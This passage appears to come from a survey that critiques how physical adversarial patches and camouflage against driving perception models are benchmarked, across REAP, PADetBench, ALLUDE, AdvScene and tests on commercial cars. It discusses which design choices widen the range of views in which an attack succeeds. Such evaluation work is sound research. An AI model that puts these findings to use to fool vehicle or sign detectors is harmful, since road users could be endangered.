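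Hingun and colleagues suggest that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had thought. Their evidence is moderate for a small patch on an undefended detector, because several choices in the test favour the detector.

The choice of algorithm affects the scores. The team ran two attacks, RP2 and DPatch, each with two optimisers, and used DPatch with PGD for its main results because it did consistently well against the defended models. Against undefended YOLOF and DINO, that pairing was the weakest of the four. RP2 with Adam scored 48.0% against YOLOF, compared with 38.9% in the main results. An attacker would use the strongest option, and newer attacks may be stronger still.

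Requiring one patch to work on every sign of a type also weakens the attack. The team designed each patch from 50 photographs for REAP-S and only five for the larger version. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect for stickers on vehicle roofs. A single printable design hid the vehicle from a segmentation model in 42% of 24 simulated aerial images, while designs made for each individual image succeeded in all 24. An attacker could not prepare a patch for one exact photograph in advance, but someone attacking a particular junction needs a patch for only one sign and its surroundings. REAP did not test this intermediate case.

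Other choices favour the attacker. The attacks were white-box, and the rendering leaves out a printer's colour errors. REAP also has no control patch, such as a plain grey square. In aerial tests by Shrestha and colleagues, adversarial designs hid vehicles from four detectors in 3% to 7% of cases, and a control of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of that. The proportion could be quite different for road signs, but some of REAP's 39% probably comes just from covering the sign.

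The lighting formula applies the same two numbers to the whole patch, so it cannot reproduce a shadow across half a sign or glare in one corner, and it could err in either direction. *MotionPatch* (2026), which places patches on pedestrians in reconstructed driving scenes, instead calculates how light falls on each part of the body.

REAP also has only one fixed view of each sign. Yuan and Zhang (2026) make this objection to both REAP and APRICOT in *AdvScene*, and propose testing a patch from many views of one reconstructed scene. With one view per sign, an ASR of 39% could mean that the patch hides some signs for a car's entire approach or every sign for part of it, and the consequences would be very different.

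Later tests with printed patches have had mixed results. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that digital patches cut YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but confidence was 0.88 with the printed patches. Woo and Lee's best digital layout was also no longer the best once printed. In contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports consistently high success rates for its printed patches in real scenes.

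Most such tests remain as small as those that REAP was meant to replace. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence on one patched speed limit sign, photographed from four distances and classified by four models. The models were right in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and 12 of 16 with it, but all 16 cases used the same sign and the same four distances. Shrestha and colleagues photographed 24 pairs of toy vehicles with and without their printed sticker and detected no effect. They calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result doesn't rule out the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

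## PADetBench, ALLUDE and testing in simulators

REAP's photographs show each sign from a single position. A simulator can move the camera around an object, then render exactly the same frames again with a different pattern on it. A team working on a street can't do this, because the sun moves while they change the wrapping on a car, and the camera never returns to quite the same place. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than forty attack methods and found that most of the experiments had compared attacks under different conditions. Shadows and viewing angles can fool a detector by themselves, so an apparent difference between two attacks may really come from the lighting or the camera angle.

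A simulator also supplies the matching clean image that outdoor tests lack and gives the exact position of every object, so nobody has to label the images by hand. It can drive a virtual car through the scene and count collisions, but the benchmarks in this section score only the detector.

Two earlier projects, CARLA-GEAR and DCI, built test images in CARLA. According to *Car-STAGE* (2025), CARLA-GEAR automatically creates photorealistic datasets for testing models against physical patches. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested a defence on a CARLA-GEAR street scene with patches on billboards. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) introduced DCI, a set of vehicle images with one part for all-round views and another for particular scenarios in depth, and tested three attacks on three detectors.

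### Twenty-three attacks in matching frames

PADetBench is much larger. Lian and colleagues took the published patterns of 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs and applied them to objects in CARLA. For each attack on a vehicle or person, they rendered 7,200 images, covering three objects in ten kinds of weather, at three places, from eight horizontal angles, two vertical angles and five distances. They rendered the same views with the object unmodified and again with random noise on its surface. Then they ran 48 detectors on the images. They performed 8,256 evaluations, counting each detector on each set of images as one and including smaller tests that vary one condition at a time.

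They define the ASR as a relative drop:

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $M$ can be any detection score, such as recall or mAP. If a detector finds 90% of the unmodified cars and 54% of the attacked ones, the ASR is $1-0.54/0.90$, or 40%. Dividing by the clean score avoids crediting the attack with objects the detector misses anyway.

The relative drop compares totals, however, so new detections can cancel out lost ones. Suppose that a detector finds eight of ten unmodified cars. An attack hides three of the eight, but its pattern causes the detector to find the two cars it had missed. Recall falls from 0.8 to 0.7, an ASR of 12.5%. REAP's formula counts only the objects that the detector found before the attack, so it would give three out of eight, or 37.5%. The relative drop can even be negative, as it is for some attacks on people in PADetBench. The researchers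 suggest that an eye-catching pattern may draw the detector's attention to the person wearing it.

PADetBench's main results use recall. Among the attacks on vehicles, the strongest overall was ACTIVE, a 2023 camouflage that covers the whole car. The paper's text reports success rates above 70% in some cases, but the highest in the recall table is 69%, against the detector DETR. Across all 48 detectors, ACTIVE's median success rate is about 26%, compared with about 20% for CAMOU, an older camouflage. The weakest was 3D²Fool, at about 3%, which is unsurprising because it was designed to fool models that estimate distance.

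Random noise has a median ASR of 9%, which is higher than 3D²Fool's. It is much more effective against some detectors, cutting Faster R-CNN's recall by 43%, compared with 68% for ACTIVE. Without the noise control, a reader would credit ACTIVE's design with the whole 68%, even though covering the car with almost any strange texture causes more than half of that drop.

Attacks on people did far worse. Lian and colleagues list median success rates for ten of them, and the highest is 7%, for a clothing pattern called AdvTexture. The rates were this low even though the team had helped the attacks by spreading each pattern over the person's entire surface. Many were originally flat chest patches, which lost their effect when the camera moved to the side. The detector CornerNet found 87% of people when they wore no pattern, 81% when AdvTexture covered only their front, and 74% when it covered them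 entirely.

Traffic signs were even harder to hide. ShapeShifter's 2018 stop sign was designed to fool Faster R-CNN, but it lowered that detector's recall only from 0.89 to 0.86. However, the benchmark's copy of Faster R-CNN comes from a later software library, so it is not the same model that the sign was designed on.

PADetBench uses existing attack patterns without redesigning them for its 48 detectors, so most of its scores measure transfer as well as physical robustness. A low score could mean that the attack fails in rain or from the side, or that it never suited the detector.

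### The argument for recall

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because an attacker wants the detector to make mistakes on real objects, and the share of real objects that it gets wrong is exactly one minus recall:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}$$

The argument for using recall rather than precision holds for hiding attacks but not for appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that do not exist. For example, a detector looks at ten pictures, each with one car, and finds every car with no false alarms. Attack A hides four of the cars, so recall falls to 0.6 while precision stays at 1. Attack B hides none but makes the detector report ten cars that do not exist, so recall stays at 1 and precision falls to 0.5. For someone who wants to know whether the detector still sees the car ahead, recall correctly ranks attack A as the more harmful, while precision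 ranks attack B as the more harmful. But recall shows no effect from attack B, even though a vehicle that brakes for nonexistent cars has a serious problem.

Recall can also stay the same when an attack lowers the detector's confidence. Suppose that attack C leaves a correct box on all ten cars but lowers the confidence of each box from 0.9 to 0.2, and the detector also reports ten false boxes with a confidence of 0.3. If boxes of any confidence count, recall is still 1, but a vehicle that ignored boxes below 0.5 would miss every car. Average precision falls, because precision is at most 0.5 at every confidence threshold.

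Something like attack C seems to have happened in PADetBench. The table shows the ASR for five of the paper's detectors, calculated from its recall and mAP figures.

| Detector | Random noise, by recall | ACTIVE, by recall | Random noise, by mAP | ACTIVE, by mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 56% | 69% | 82% | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 43% | 68% | 51% | 82% |
| EfficientNet | 0% | 7% | 19% | 43% |
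| DDQ | 1% | 1% | 32% | 44% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 16% |

The researchers single out EfficientNet, the YOLO series, RTMDet and DDQ as the most robust detectors. DDQ is as hard to fool as YOLOv5 when measured by recall, but the ACTIVE attack cuts its mAP by almost half. DDQ still put a box on 97% of the attacked cars, but it must have ranked many of those boxes below false ones. The paper describes the "50" in its scores as a confidence threshold of 0.5, which would exclude low-confidence boxes. However, the number normally refers to the required overlap between predicted and true boxes, which fits the very high recall figures better.

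An attack can improve a detector's performance on one score and worsen it on another. AdvTexture raised YOLOX's recall for people from 0.69 to 0.73 but lowered its mAP from 0.45 to 0.39, a success rate of 12%.

Recall is a good score for a hiding attack if the paper states the confidence threshold and uses one that would be realistic in a real product. Without a stated threshold, mAP is the safer choice, although it mixes missed cars with false alarms. Lian and colleagues publish both scores, so readers can compare them.

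### Distance, angle and weather

The team also varied one condition at a time, with about 100 images for each. The table shows recall for three detectors. Each cell lists the figures for the unmodified car, the car with random noise and the car with ACTIVE.

| Condition varied | ATSS | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.56 |
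| Distance | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.89 / 0.76 |
| Horizontal angle | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.86 / 0.77 |
| Vertical angle | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.85 / 0.49 / 0.46 |

For most detectors, recall fell furthest when the camera moved up and down. ACTIVE had no effect on YOLOv8 in the other three tests but hid about a third of the cars in this one. A view from high above a car shows mainly the roof and bonnet, which may give the detector fewer familiar parts to recognise. Faster R-CNN already missed 15% of the unmodified cars in these views, and noise hid nearly as many cars as ACTIVE did.

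The main experiment used only two vertical angles. Adding a few steeper ones could have made the YOLO detectors look much less robust. The choice of angles would also matter to anyone who expects attacks to be viewed from drones or high cameras rather than from cars.

Harsh conditions can also make an attack less effective. ACTIVE reported that its camouflage reduced YOLOv7's score from 93 to 42. When Lian and colleagues removed the rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant views from their benchmark, they got almost the same result, 93 to 41. In the full benchmark, the camouflage lowered YOLOv7's mAP only from 0.91 to 0.76. The smaller drop comes largely from scenes that the original test left out.

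### Patches pasted onto finished frames

PADetBench puts each pattern on the object before the simulator renders the scene. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALLUDE* that many other studies instead render the scene with a plain coloured rectangle where the patch will go. Software then finds the rectangle's corners in each finished frame and pastes the patch over it.

The corner positions can be off by a couple of pixels, and by a different amount in each frame, so the patch changes as the camera moves in a way that a printed patch would not. The pasted patch also ignores the light in the scene. Phute and colleagues conclude that pasting patches this way makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are. They illustrate the problem but do not measure its size, and small placement errors could just as well weaken an attack by spoiling a delicate pattern. The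 lighting claim has better support, since patches in REAP also scored higher without the lighting adjustment.

In ALLUDE, the pattern is part of the object. The simulator runs on Unreal Engine 5, a newer version of the game engine that CARLA uses. An attack's designer needs to know how each small change to a texture would affect the detector's output, but a game engine cannot calculate this. ALLUDE therefore passes the scene to a second renderer that can calculate this, uses it to improve the texture, and returns the texture to the game engine for testing.

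### When the detector fails without an attack

ALLUDE offers ten objects (each in its own scene), nine kinds of weather, five camera paths, three detectors and four algorithms for designing the attack, which makes 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues ran 100 of them, or 1.85%, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method spreads the sample evenly over each factor, so every object appears ten times and every camera path 20 times. It works well for finding the factors that matter most, but 100 runs are too few to show how the factors interact.

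In 14 of the 100 combinations, six of them involving benches, the detector missed the object even without an attack. The team excluded these 14, and 40 of the remaining 86 attacks succeeded, an ASR of 46.5%. Many papers define the ASR as the share of frames in which the detector misses the target. By that definition, all 14 would probably have counted as successes, which would have raised the rate to 54%.

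The team gives this as its reason for reporting mAP instead of the ASR. It counted any attack that left the mAP below 0.5 as a success. But mAP does not solve the problem by itself, because an object that the detector cannot find anyway has an mAP of zero with or without the attack. Leaving out the 14 cases protected the result, and the team could have done the same with the ASR. The fixed limit of 0.5 leaves a smaller version of the same fault, since a detector that scored 0.55 on the unmodified object would count as fooled after only a small drop. A relative drop, as in PADetBench, would deal with these partial failures, although it is undefined when the clean score is zero.

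Success depended mainly on the object. The attacks hid the traffic light in 8 of 8 cases and the bus in 8 of 10, but the pedestrian in only 1 of 10 and the fire hydrant in none. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants by their outlines, which a surface pattern cannot change. The test also limited the attack on the pedestrian to clothing, while most other objects had patterns all over. Each object appeared in only one scene, so a low success rate could reflect the background rather than the object.

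The camera path came second. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera, in 65% with a close orbit, in 45% with a wide one and in 20% when the camera flew past. With a fixed camera in front of the object they succeeded in 41%, less often than with either orbit, although the researchers describe fixed cameras as the easiest to fool.

In ALLUDE's tests, attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 48% on DETR and 38% on YOLOv11, but neither the detector nor the weather had a statistically significant effect. That seems to contradict PADetBench, where ACTIVE's success ranged from 1% to 69% depending on the detector. The difference is probably due to test design, because ALLUDE made a new texture for each combination, using the same detector and weather as in the test, so its attacks never had to transfer. ALLUDE could also have missed a real effect, since its 86 results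 were spread over so many conditions.

### Published camouflage in new conditions

Because a real attacker cannot repaint a car whenever it rains, Phute and colleagues tested three published camouflages in ALLUDE without changing them, all on the same model of car, an Audi E-Tron. CAMOU was designed against Mask R-CNN, while FCA and *RAUCA* (2024) were designed against YOLOv3, RAUCA with 16 kinds of simulated weather. The test used DETR, so all three had to transfer to a new detector. For comparison, Phute and colleagues added their own texture, designed directly against DETR from one raised viewpoint at noon.

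Every figure here is an mAP, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The weather tests used the raised viewpoint, and the camera tests used clear weather at noon.

| Condition | Unmodified | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
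| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed camera in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
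| Fly-past | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Close orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Changing the camera weakened RAUCA, which went from 0.00 to an average of 0.46, and ALLUDE's own texture, which went from 0.00 to 0.71. Changing the weather weakened neither, and both stayed at 0.00 throughout, although the paper's abstract says that every attack weakened under these tests. CAMOU and FCA failed at clear noon and did better at dusk, at night and in heavier rain. Random noise also did better in those conditions, which suggests that DETR is worse at detecting any unusually coloured car in them. CAMOU was no better than noise on any of the four other camera paths.

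Many of the weather figures are exactly 0 or 1 because the camera stood still for all 48 frames of each test, which makes each figure close to a single observation.

RAUCA did better than the texture designed for DETR itself on all the other camera paths. RAUCA was prepared for many conditions, while the DETR texture was made with full knowledge of the victim model but for a single view. At clear noon from the raised viewpoint, both scored 0.00, so a test limited to that condition would have shown no difference between them.

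### Whether the rankings hold for printed objects

CAMOU ranked very differently in the two benchmarks, though both tested it against DETR. In PADetBench, it was the most damaging of the vehicle attacks by mAP, cutting the score from 0.64 to 0.03, while random noise cut it to 0.11. In ALLUDE, it was the weakest of the three published attacks. Weather must explain part of the difference, since PADetBench averages over ten kinds of weather and CAMOU did well in ALLUDE's darker and wetter scenes. The cars, the version of the game engine and the camera positions also differed. Because an attack can rank first in one simulator and last in another, its rank in either is weak evidence of how well it would work when painted on a real vehicle.

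Neither team printed anything. Lian and colleagues checked realism with a short quiz in which readers try to pick out the simulated pictures from a set that is entirely simulated. Pictures that fool people could still differ from photographs in ways that affect a detector, such as in fine texture or how paint reflects the sky. CARLA also shows a pattern in its exact digital colours, without the changes that printing can introduce.

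Phute and colleagues found RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest, as in RAUCA's own paper, and take some reassurance from this. Their results are consistent with published ones, but that does not replace a comparison with printed copies.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Liu and colleagues' car pattern kept most of its effect on a model car, but a result for one pattern doesn't show whether a ranking of several would stay the same. Shrestha and colleagues' toy-vehicle test was too small to confirm or rule out their simulated result. Woo and Lee saw a ranking reverse after printing, but they compared the prints with edited images rather than with simulator images.

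A direct check would print several attacks, photograph them under matching conditions and compare their ranking with the simulated one. *RAUCA* used a suitable set-up, printing its own camouflage and four rivals (DAS, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE), sticking them on 1:12 models of the Audi E-Tron, and photographing them with a phone at different times of day. Three of the four rivals are also in PADetBench. Five designs can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match between the model cars and the simulator would be unlikely to happen by chance. The ranking might still differ for a full-size car seen from forty metres.

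## AdvScene and the range of views in which a patch works

In ALLUDE's tests, the RAUCA camouflage hid a car completely from one raised viewpoint but only part of the time along other camera paths. A single success rate hides such differences. Yuan and Zhang instead propose reporting the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which one fixed patch works. They want to measure scene robustness, which is how well a patch keeps working in a real place as the camera's position and the surroundings change. Their framework, AdvScene, estimates the envelope inside a 3D copy of a real scene. It combines real places, as in REAP and APRICOT, with a movable camera, as in CARLA-based tests.

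### A region instead of a rate

Let $\theta$ be one viewing condition and $\Theta$ the whole range under test. Nine numbers describe each condition: three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the object (horizontal angle, vertical angle and distance), and three for the zoom and the sideways and vertical shift of the image. $S(\theta)$ equals 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 otherwise. The envelope is

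$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta\mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

or, in words, all the conditions in which the patch succeeds. The ordinary ASR is the share of tested conditions that fall inside the envelope, so very different envelopes can have the same ASR. The table shows success rates for two hypothetical patches on a road sign:

| Distance | Patch A, 0–15° | Patch A, 15–30° | Patch A, 30–45° | Patch B, 0–15° | Patch B, 15–30° | Patch B, 30–45° |
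|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 90% | 30% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10–20 m | 90% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20–40 m | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both patches average 40%. Patch A works from nearly straight ahead at any distance, while patch B works at close range from any angle.

Some papers still report a single success rate averaged over viewpoints. *VIPA* (2026), published in November, tests an attack that projects light onto an object. The team photographed each of five scenes from 20 random positions. Averaged over positions and three classifiers, the success rate was 75%, counting any wrong label as a success. In the scene that the paper uses as an example, every position was 63 to 75 centimetres from the object and at least 10° to one side, so the average doesn't show how well the attack works from farther away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches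 Against Pedestrian Detection Models* comes closer to measuring the range of views in which a patch works, because it reports success separately for each distance and angle. Its patch worked best from straight ahead and at 1 to 1.5 metres, but the only angles tested were straight ahead and 30° to either side, so the results show only roughly how success varies with angle.

### Rebuilding a real scene

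AdvScene first builds a 3D model of a scene from photographs taken from many sides, without the patch. It uses Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. Software works out where the camera was for each photograph, which also yields a sparse set of 3D points. Gaussian splatting then places a soft, partly transparent blob of colour at each point and adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and opacity until the pictures they produce match the photographs, adding more blobs where detail is missing. The scenes in the 2023 paper needed one to five million blobs each.

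To draw the scene from a new position, the software blends the blobs that cover each pixel, from nearest to farthest:

$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $C$ is the pixel's colour, $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$th blob, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.7, it supplies 70% of the colour, and whatever is behind it supplies the rest. Kerbl and colleagues found visible faults in parts of a scene that the photographs covered poorly and in new views that overlapped little with the photographs, so an envelope is least reliable at its outer limits.

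Yuan and Zhang then choose one view, the anchor view, and use an existing method to design a patch for it. Putting that patch into the model is hard because one picture doesn't determine where the patch is in space. A layer of colour floating in front of a sign can look exactly like a patch stuck to it until the camera moves. The embedding method recolours the blobs already on the sign and adds finer ones to carry the pattern, and it keeps the new ones close to a plane fitted to the sign's surface. It also penalises any change outside the patch, in the anchor view and in other views.

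AdvScene tested its method by removing one part at a time. Without the finer blobs, the average error within the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the constraint that holds the patch to the surface, the error fell slightly, to 0.115, but the geometry got worse, so a close match in the anchor view does not prove that the patch is in the right place.

Finally, the software renders the scene from each new viewpoint with and without the patch, and the victim model processes both images. For attacks that only need the model to be wrong, the attack gain is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it.

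### The check against printed patches

To find out whether the renders predict real results, Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, a paper envelope and a binder. They took about 305 images per scene, estimated the camera's position for each photograph of the patched object, and rendered the 3D model from the same position. For comparison, they also tried a flat method, which tilts and scales the patch as a 2D picture and pastes it onto a clean render. They defined agreement as

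$$1-\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{printed}}\big|$$

The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of photographs and the AdvScene renders in 45.96%, an agreement of 99.30%. The flat method gave 51.72%, an agreement of 93.54%. The success rates vary much more by distance and angle:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat method | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
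| | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

The flat method overestimated success in two of the eight rows, both for close views from an angle, and underestimated it in the other six. In the worse overestimate, it predicted 60% success where the printed patch almost never worked. The researchers think these overestimates occur because the flat method keeps a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side.

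AdvScene's results were within six percentage points of the printed patch's at every angle for distances up to three metres. Beyond that, they were 15 to 17 points too high, and the flat method was more accurate. AdvScene suggests that small errors in the model matter more when the object fills fewer pixels, and bases its main conclusions on near and medium distances.

The 99.30% figure overstates AdvScene's accuracy because estimates that are too high in some rows cancel estimates that are too low in others. If each row counts equally, AdvScene's average error is 6.3 points, about nine times the 0.7 points that 99.30% implies. AdvScene is still clearly more accurate than the flat method, which has an average error of 19.0 points.

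Errors can also cancel within a row, because the measure compares only success rates. If a printed patch works in five of ten photographs and the renders show it working in the other five, both success rates are 50% and the agreement is 100%, even though the renders are wrong about every view. An envelope specifies the views in which a patch works, so agreement view by view would be the better test. The researchers had the matched pairs needed to compute it.

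Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) used a stricter check in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, which studied an older way of rebuilding scenes. They ran detectors on real driving images and on renders of the same views, then scored each set of detections as if the other were the correct answer. The score is high only if a detector makes the same mistakes on both. It fell as objects got farther away, much as AdvScene's accuracy did. Even without an attack, rendering cut one detector's mAP by more than half. *DecoupleGS* (2026), a driving simulator based on splatting, compares how driving software behaves instead. The error in the software's planned paths was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 metres on rendered ones. These are also averages, so the software could still make different mistakes on the two sets of images.

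The physical check also covered only one kind of attack on one model, in which the patch had to make a vision transformer output the attacker's chosen label. AdvScene did not test any printed patch on a detector, although all of its driving results come from detectors.

### Envelopes in 87 scenes

Yuan and Zhang then measured envelopes in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and in 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset. They varied each of the nine numbers in turn, using 91 values with three slight variations of each, or 2,457 views per scene. These views sample the envelope thinly, because varying one number at a time misses the effects of combined changes. For example, a patch might still work after a 30° turn or a doubling of the distance, but fail with both.

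On CO3D, attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label succeeded most often near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks that needed only a wrong label, or that hid the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views but also weakened away from the anchor. Rolling the camera had little effect, since it leaves the patch the same size and shape in the image. Zooming in helped until the effect levelled off or the surroundings went out of frame. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

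The Waymo envelopes were lopsided. Moving the camera one way from the anchor view weakened a patch more than moving it the other way, because a car sees a roadside sign from one side. Part of this comes from the measurement method, since the anchor views were not frontal and a sweep centred on an angled view will look uneven even if the patch works equally well from left and right. The envelopes also differed in shape between the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The Waymo results are weaker evidence than those from CO3D because most of a car's views of a sign are from well beyond three metres, where the physical check was least encouraging.

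The range of views in which a patch works in one scene may not carry over to another. AdvScene designed patches for an object, such as a book, in one CO3D scene and tested them on objects of the same kind in other scenes. The success rate fell almost to the rate without any patch. Each patch was designed from a single view for a single label, which makes transfer between scenes especially hard.

AdvScene also examined which design choices widen the range of views in which a patch works. Patches designed without EOT had almost no success away from the anchor view. Mild EOT helped slightly and strong EOT helped a great deal, but the strongest setting did not consistently improve results further. Nearly all the benefit came from simulating geometric changes, such as rotation and scale. Simulating only blur or camera noise left success close to zero.

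Three other common design terms hardly changed the range of views in which a patch worked. One favours printable colours, one favours smooth patterns, and one limits the size of the pixel changes. The result for printable colours is weak evidence about real patches, because the tests used only rendered scenes, where an attacker loses nothing by using colours that no printer can reproduce. Because limiting the pixel changes had so little effect, the researchers infer that a patch can be less visually aggressive without losing robustness, but they did not ask people to rate the patches.

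AdvScene is limited to flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes. It doesn't simulate changes in weather, shadows, motion blur or reflections, all of which could narrow the range of views in which a patch works in the real world. Newer reconstructions may remove the restriction to static scenes. *Real2Sim* (2026), for example, models moving objects in Waymo recordings separately from the background, so that software can edit them individually.

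### Which views should count

A camera does not meet every viewing condition equally often. If $w_b$ is the share of a camera's views that fall in bin $b$ (one combination of distance and angle), a success rate for that camera is

$$\text{ASR}_w=\sum_b w_b\,\text{ASR}_b$$

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) worked out such weights for a car in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has the size $s=fL/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length. A car at constant speed covers the same distance between consecutive frames, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The sign therefore appears 50 pixels wide about four times as often as 100 pixels wide. Earlier attack designs sampled sizes uniformly, which gives close views too much weight.

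The two hypothetical patches get different scores under these weights. Suppose the sign stands 2.7 metres to the side of the camera's path and faces the traffic. The car sees the sign at less than 15° from beyond 10 metres, and at 15° to 30° between 10 and 5 metres. The three distance ranges are 5, 10 and 20 metres long, so they receive weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Patch A then scores 81% and patch B 21%. For a security camera that sees the sign only from 5 to 10 metres, equally often from all three angles, patch A scores 40% and patch B 90%. Readers can apply the weights for their own camera if a team publishes the whole grid, but not if it publishes only a single average.

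The order of the views matters too. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations should report whether a failure persists over time. A patch that works for one unbroken stretch of a car's approach can have the same weighted rate as one that works in alternate frames. Tracing the car's path through the envelope would distinguish the two.

For a stop sign, some views hardly matter, because a car too close to brake in time will pass the stop line whatever it detects. Wang and colleagues tested one patch that had an average ASR of 71.2% over distances from 4 to 45 metres, but only 33.1% between 5 and 20 metres, where detection could affect whether the car stopped. Even 33.1% overstates the patch's effect, because in that range the detector found the patched sign 67% of the time on average and the clean sign 68% of the time. Beyond 20 metres the detector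 never found the clean sign either, but every miss of the patched sign still counted as a success for the patch.

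## Tests on commercial cars and the effect of remembered signs

Researchers have tested most physical attacks on road signs only on models they can run on their own computers. Commercial cars have closed systems for traffic sign recognition, which read signs through a camera and display them to the driver. Outsiders can see only the display. The few earlier studies of such systems each tested one vehicle model, sometimes without naming it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested three published attacks on four car models to find out whether any of the attacks worked generally.

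### Thirty combinations of car, sign and attack

RP2, SIB and FTE are all hiding attacks. Eykholt and colleagues used RP2 to make their stickers, Zhao's team published SIB in 2019, and Jia's team published FTE in 2022. These three were the only hiding attacks that had transferred to unseen models in physical tests, so they had the best chance against a closed system. The team testing the cars made each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, once with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and once with Faster R-CNN. Not every car reads both signs, so the four cars gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, that made 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

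The tests took place outdoors between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days, with the car moving at 5 mph. The researchers used a light meter to keep every run between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign when the driver needed it, and succeeded otherwise. Each approach to the sign therefore counted as one trial, however many frames the car's camera recorded.

The team published a list of five models, including one it had not tested, and did not say which results came from which model, in order to protect the manufacturers. The tested cars account for at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

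The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to unseen models in the three original papers.

That average combines 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. The 18.9% is the share of outdoor frames in which Eykholt's stickers hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN. So the 51.6% comes from single frames and academic models, while the 6.67% comes from whole approaches and commercial cars. The comparison shows that the published figures are poor predictors of what happens in a car, but it can't separate the effect of a harder model from the effect of a different way of counting.

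Both successes seem to have involved stop signs, because *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks on speed limit signs had a 0% success rate on commercial cars. However, the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* reproduces pictures from the original FTE paper in which the attack hides a speed limit sign from a "brand-new vehicle". That success on one car did not carry over to the cars in the larger study.

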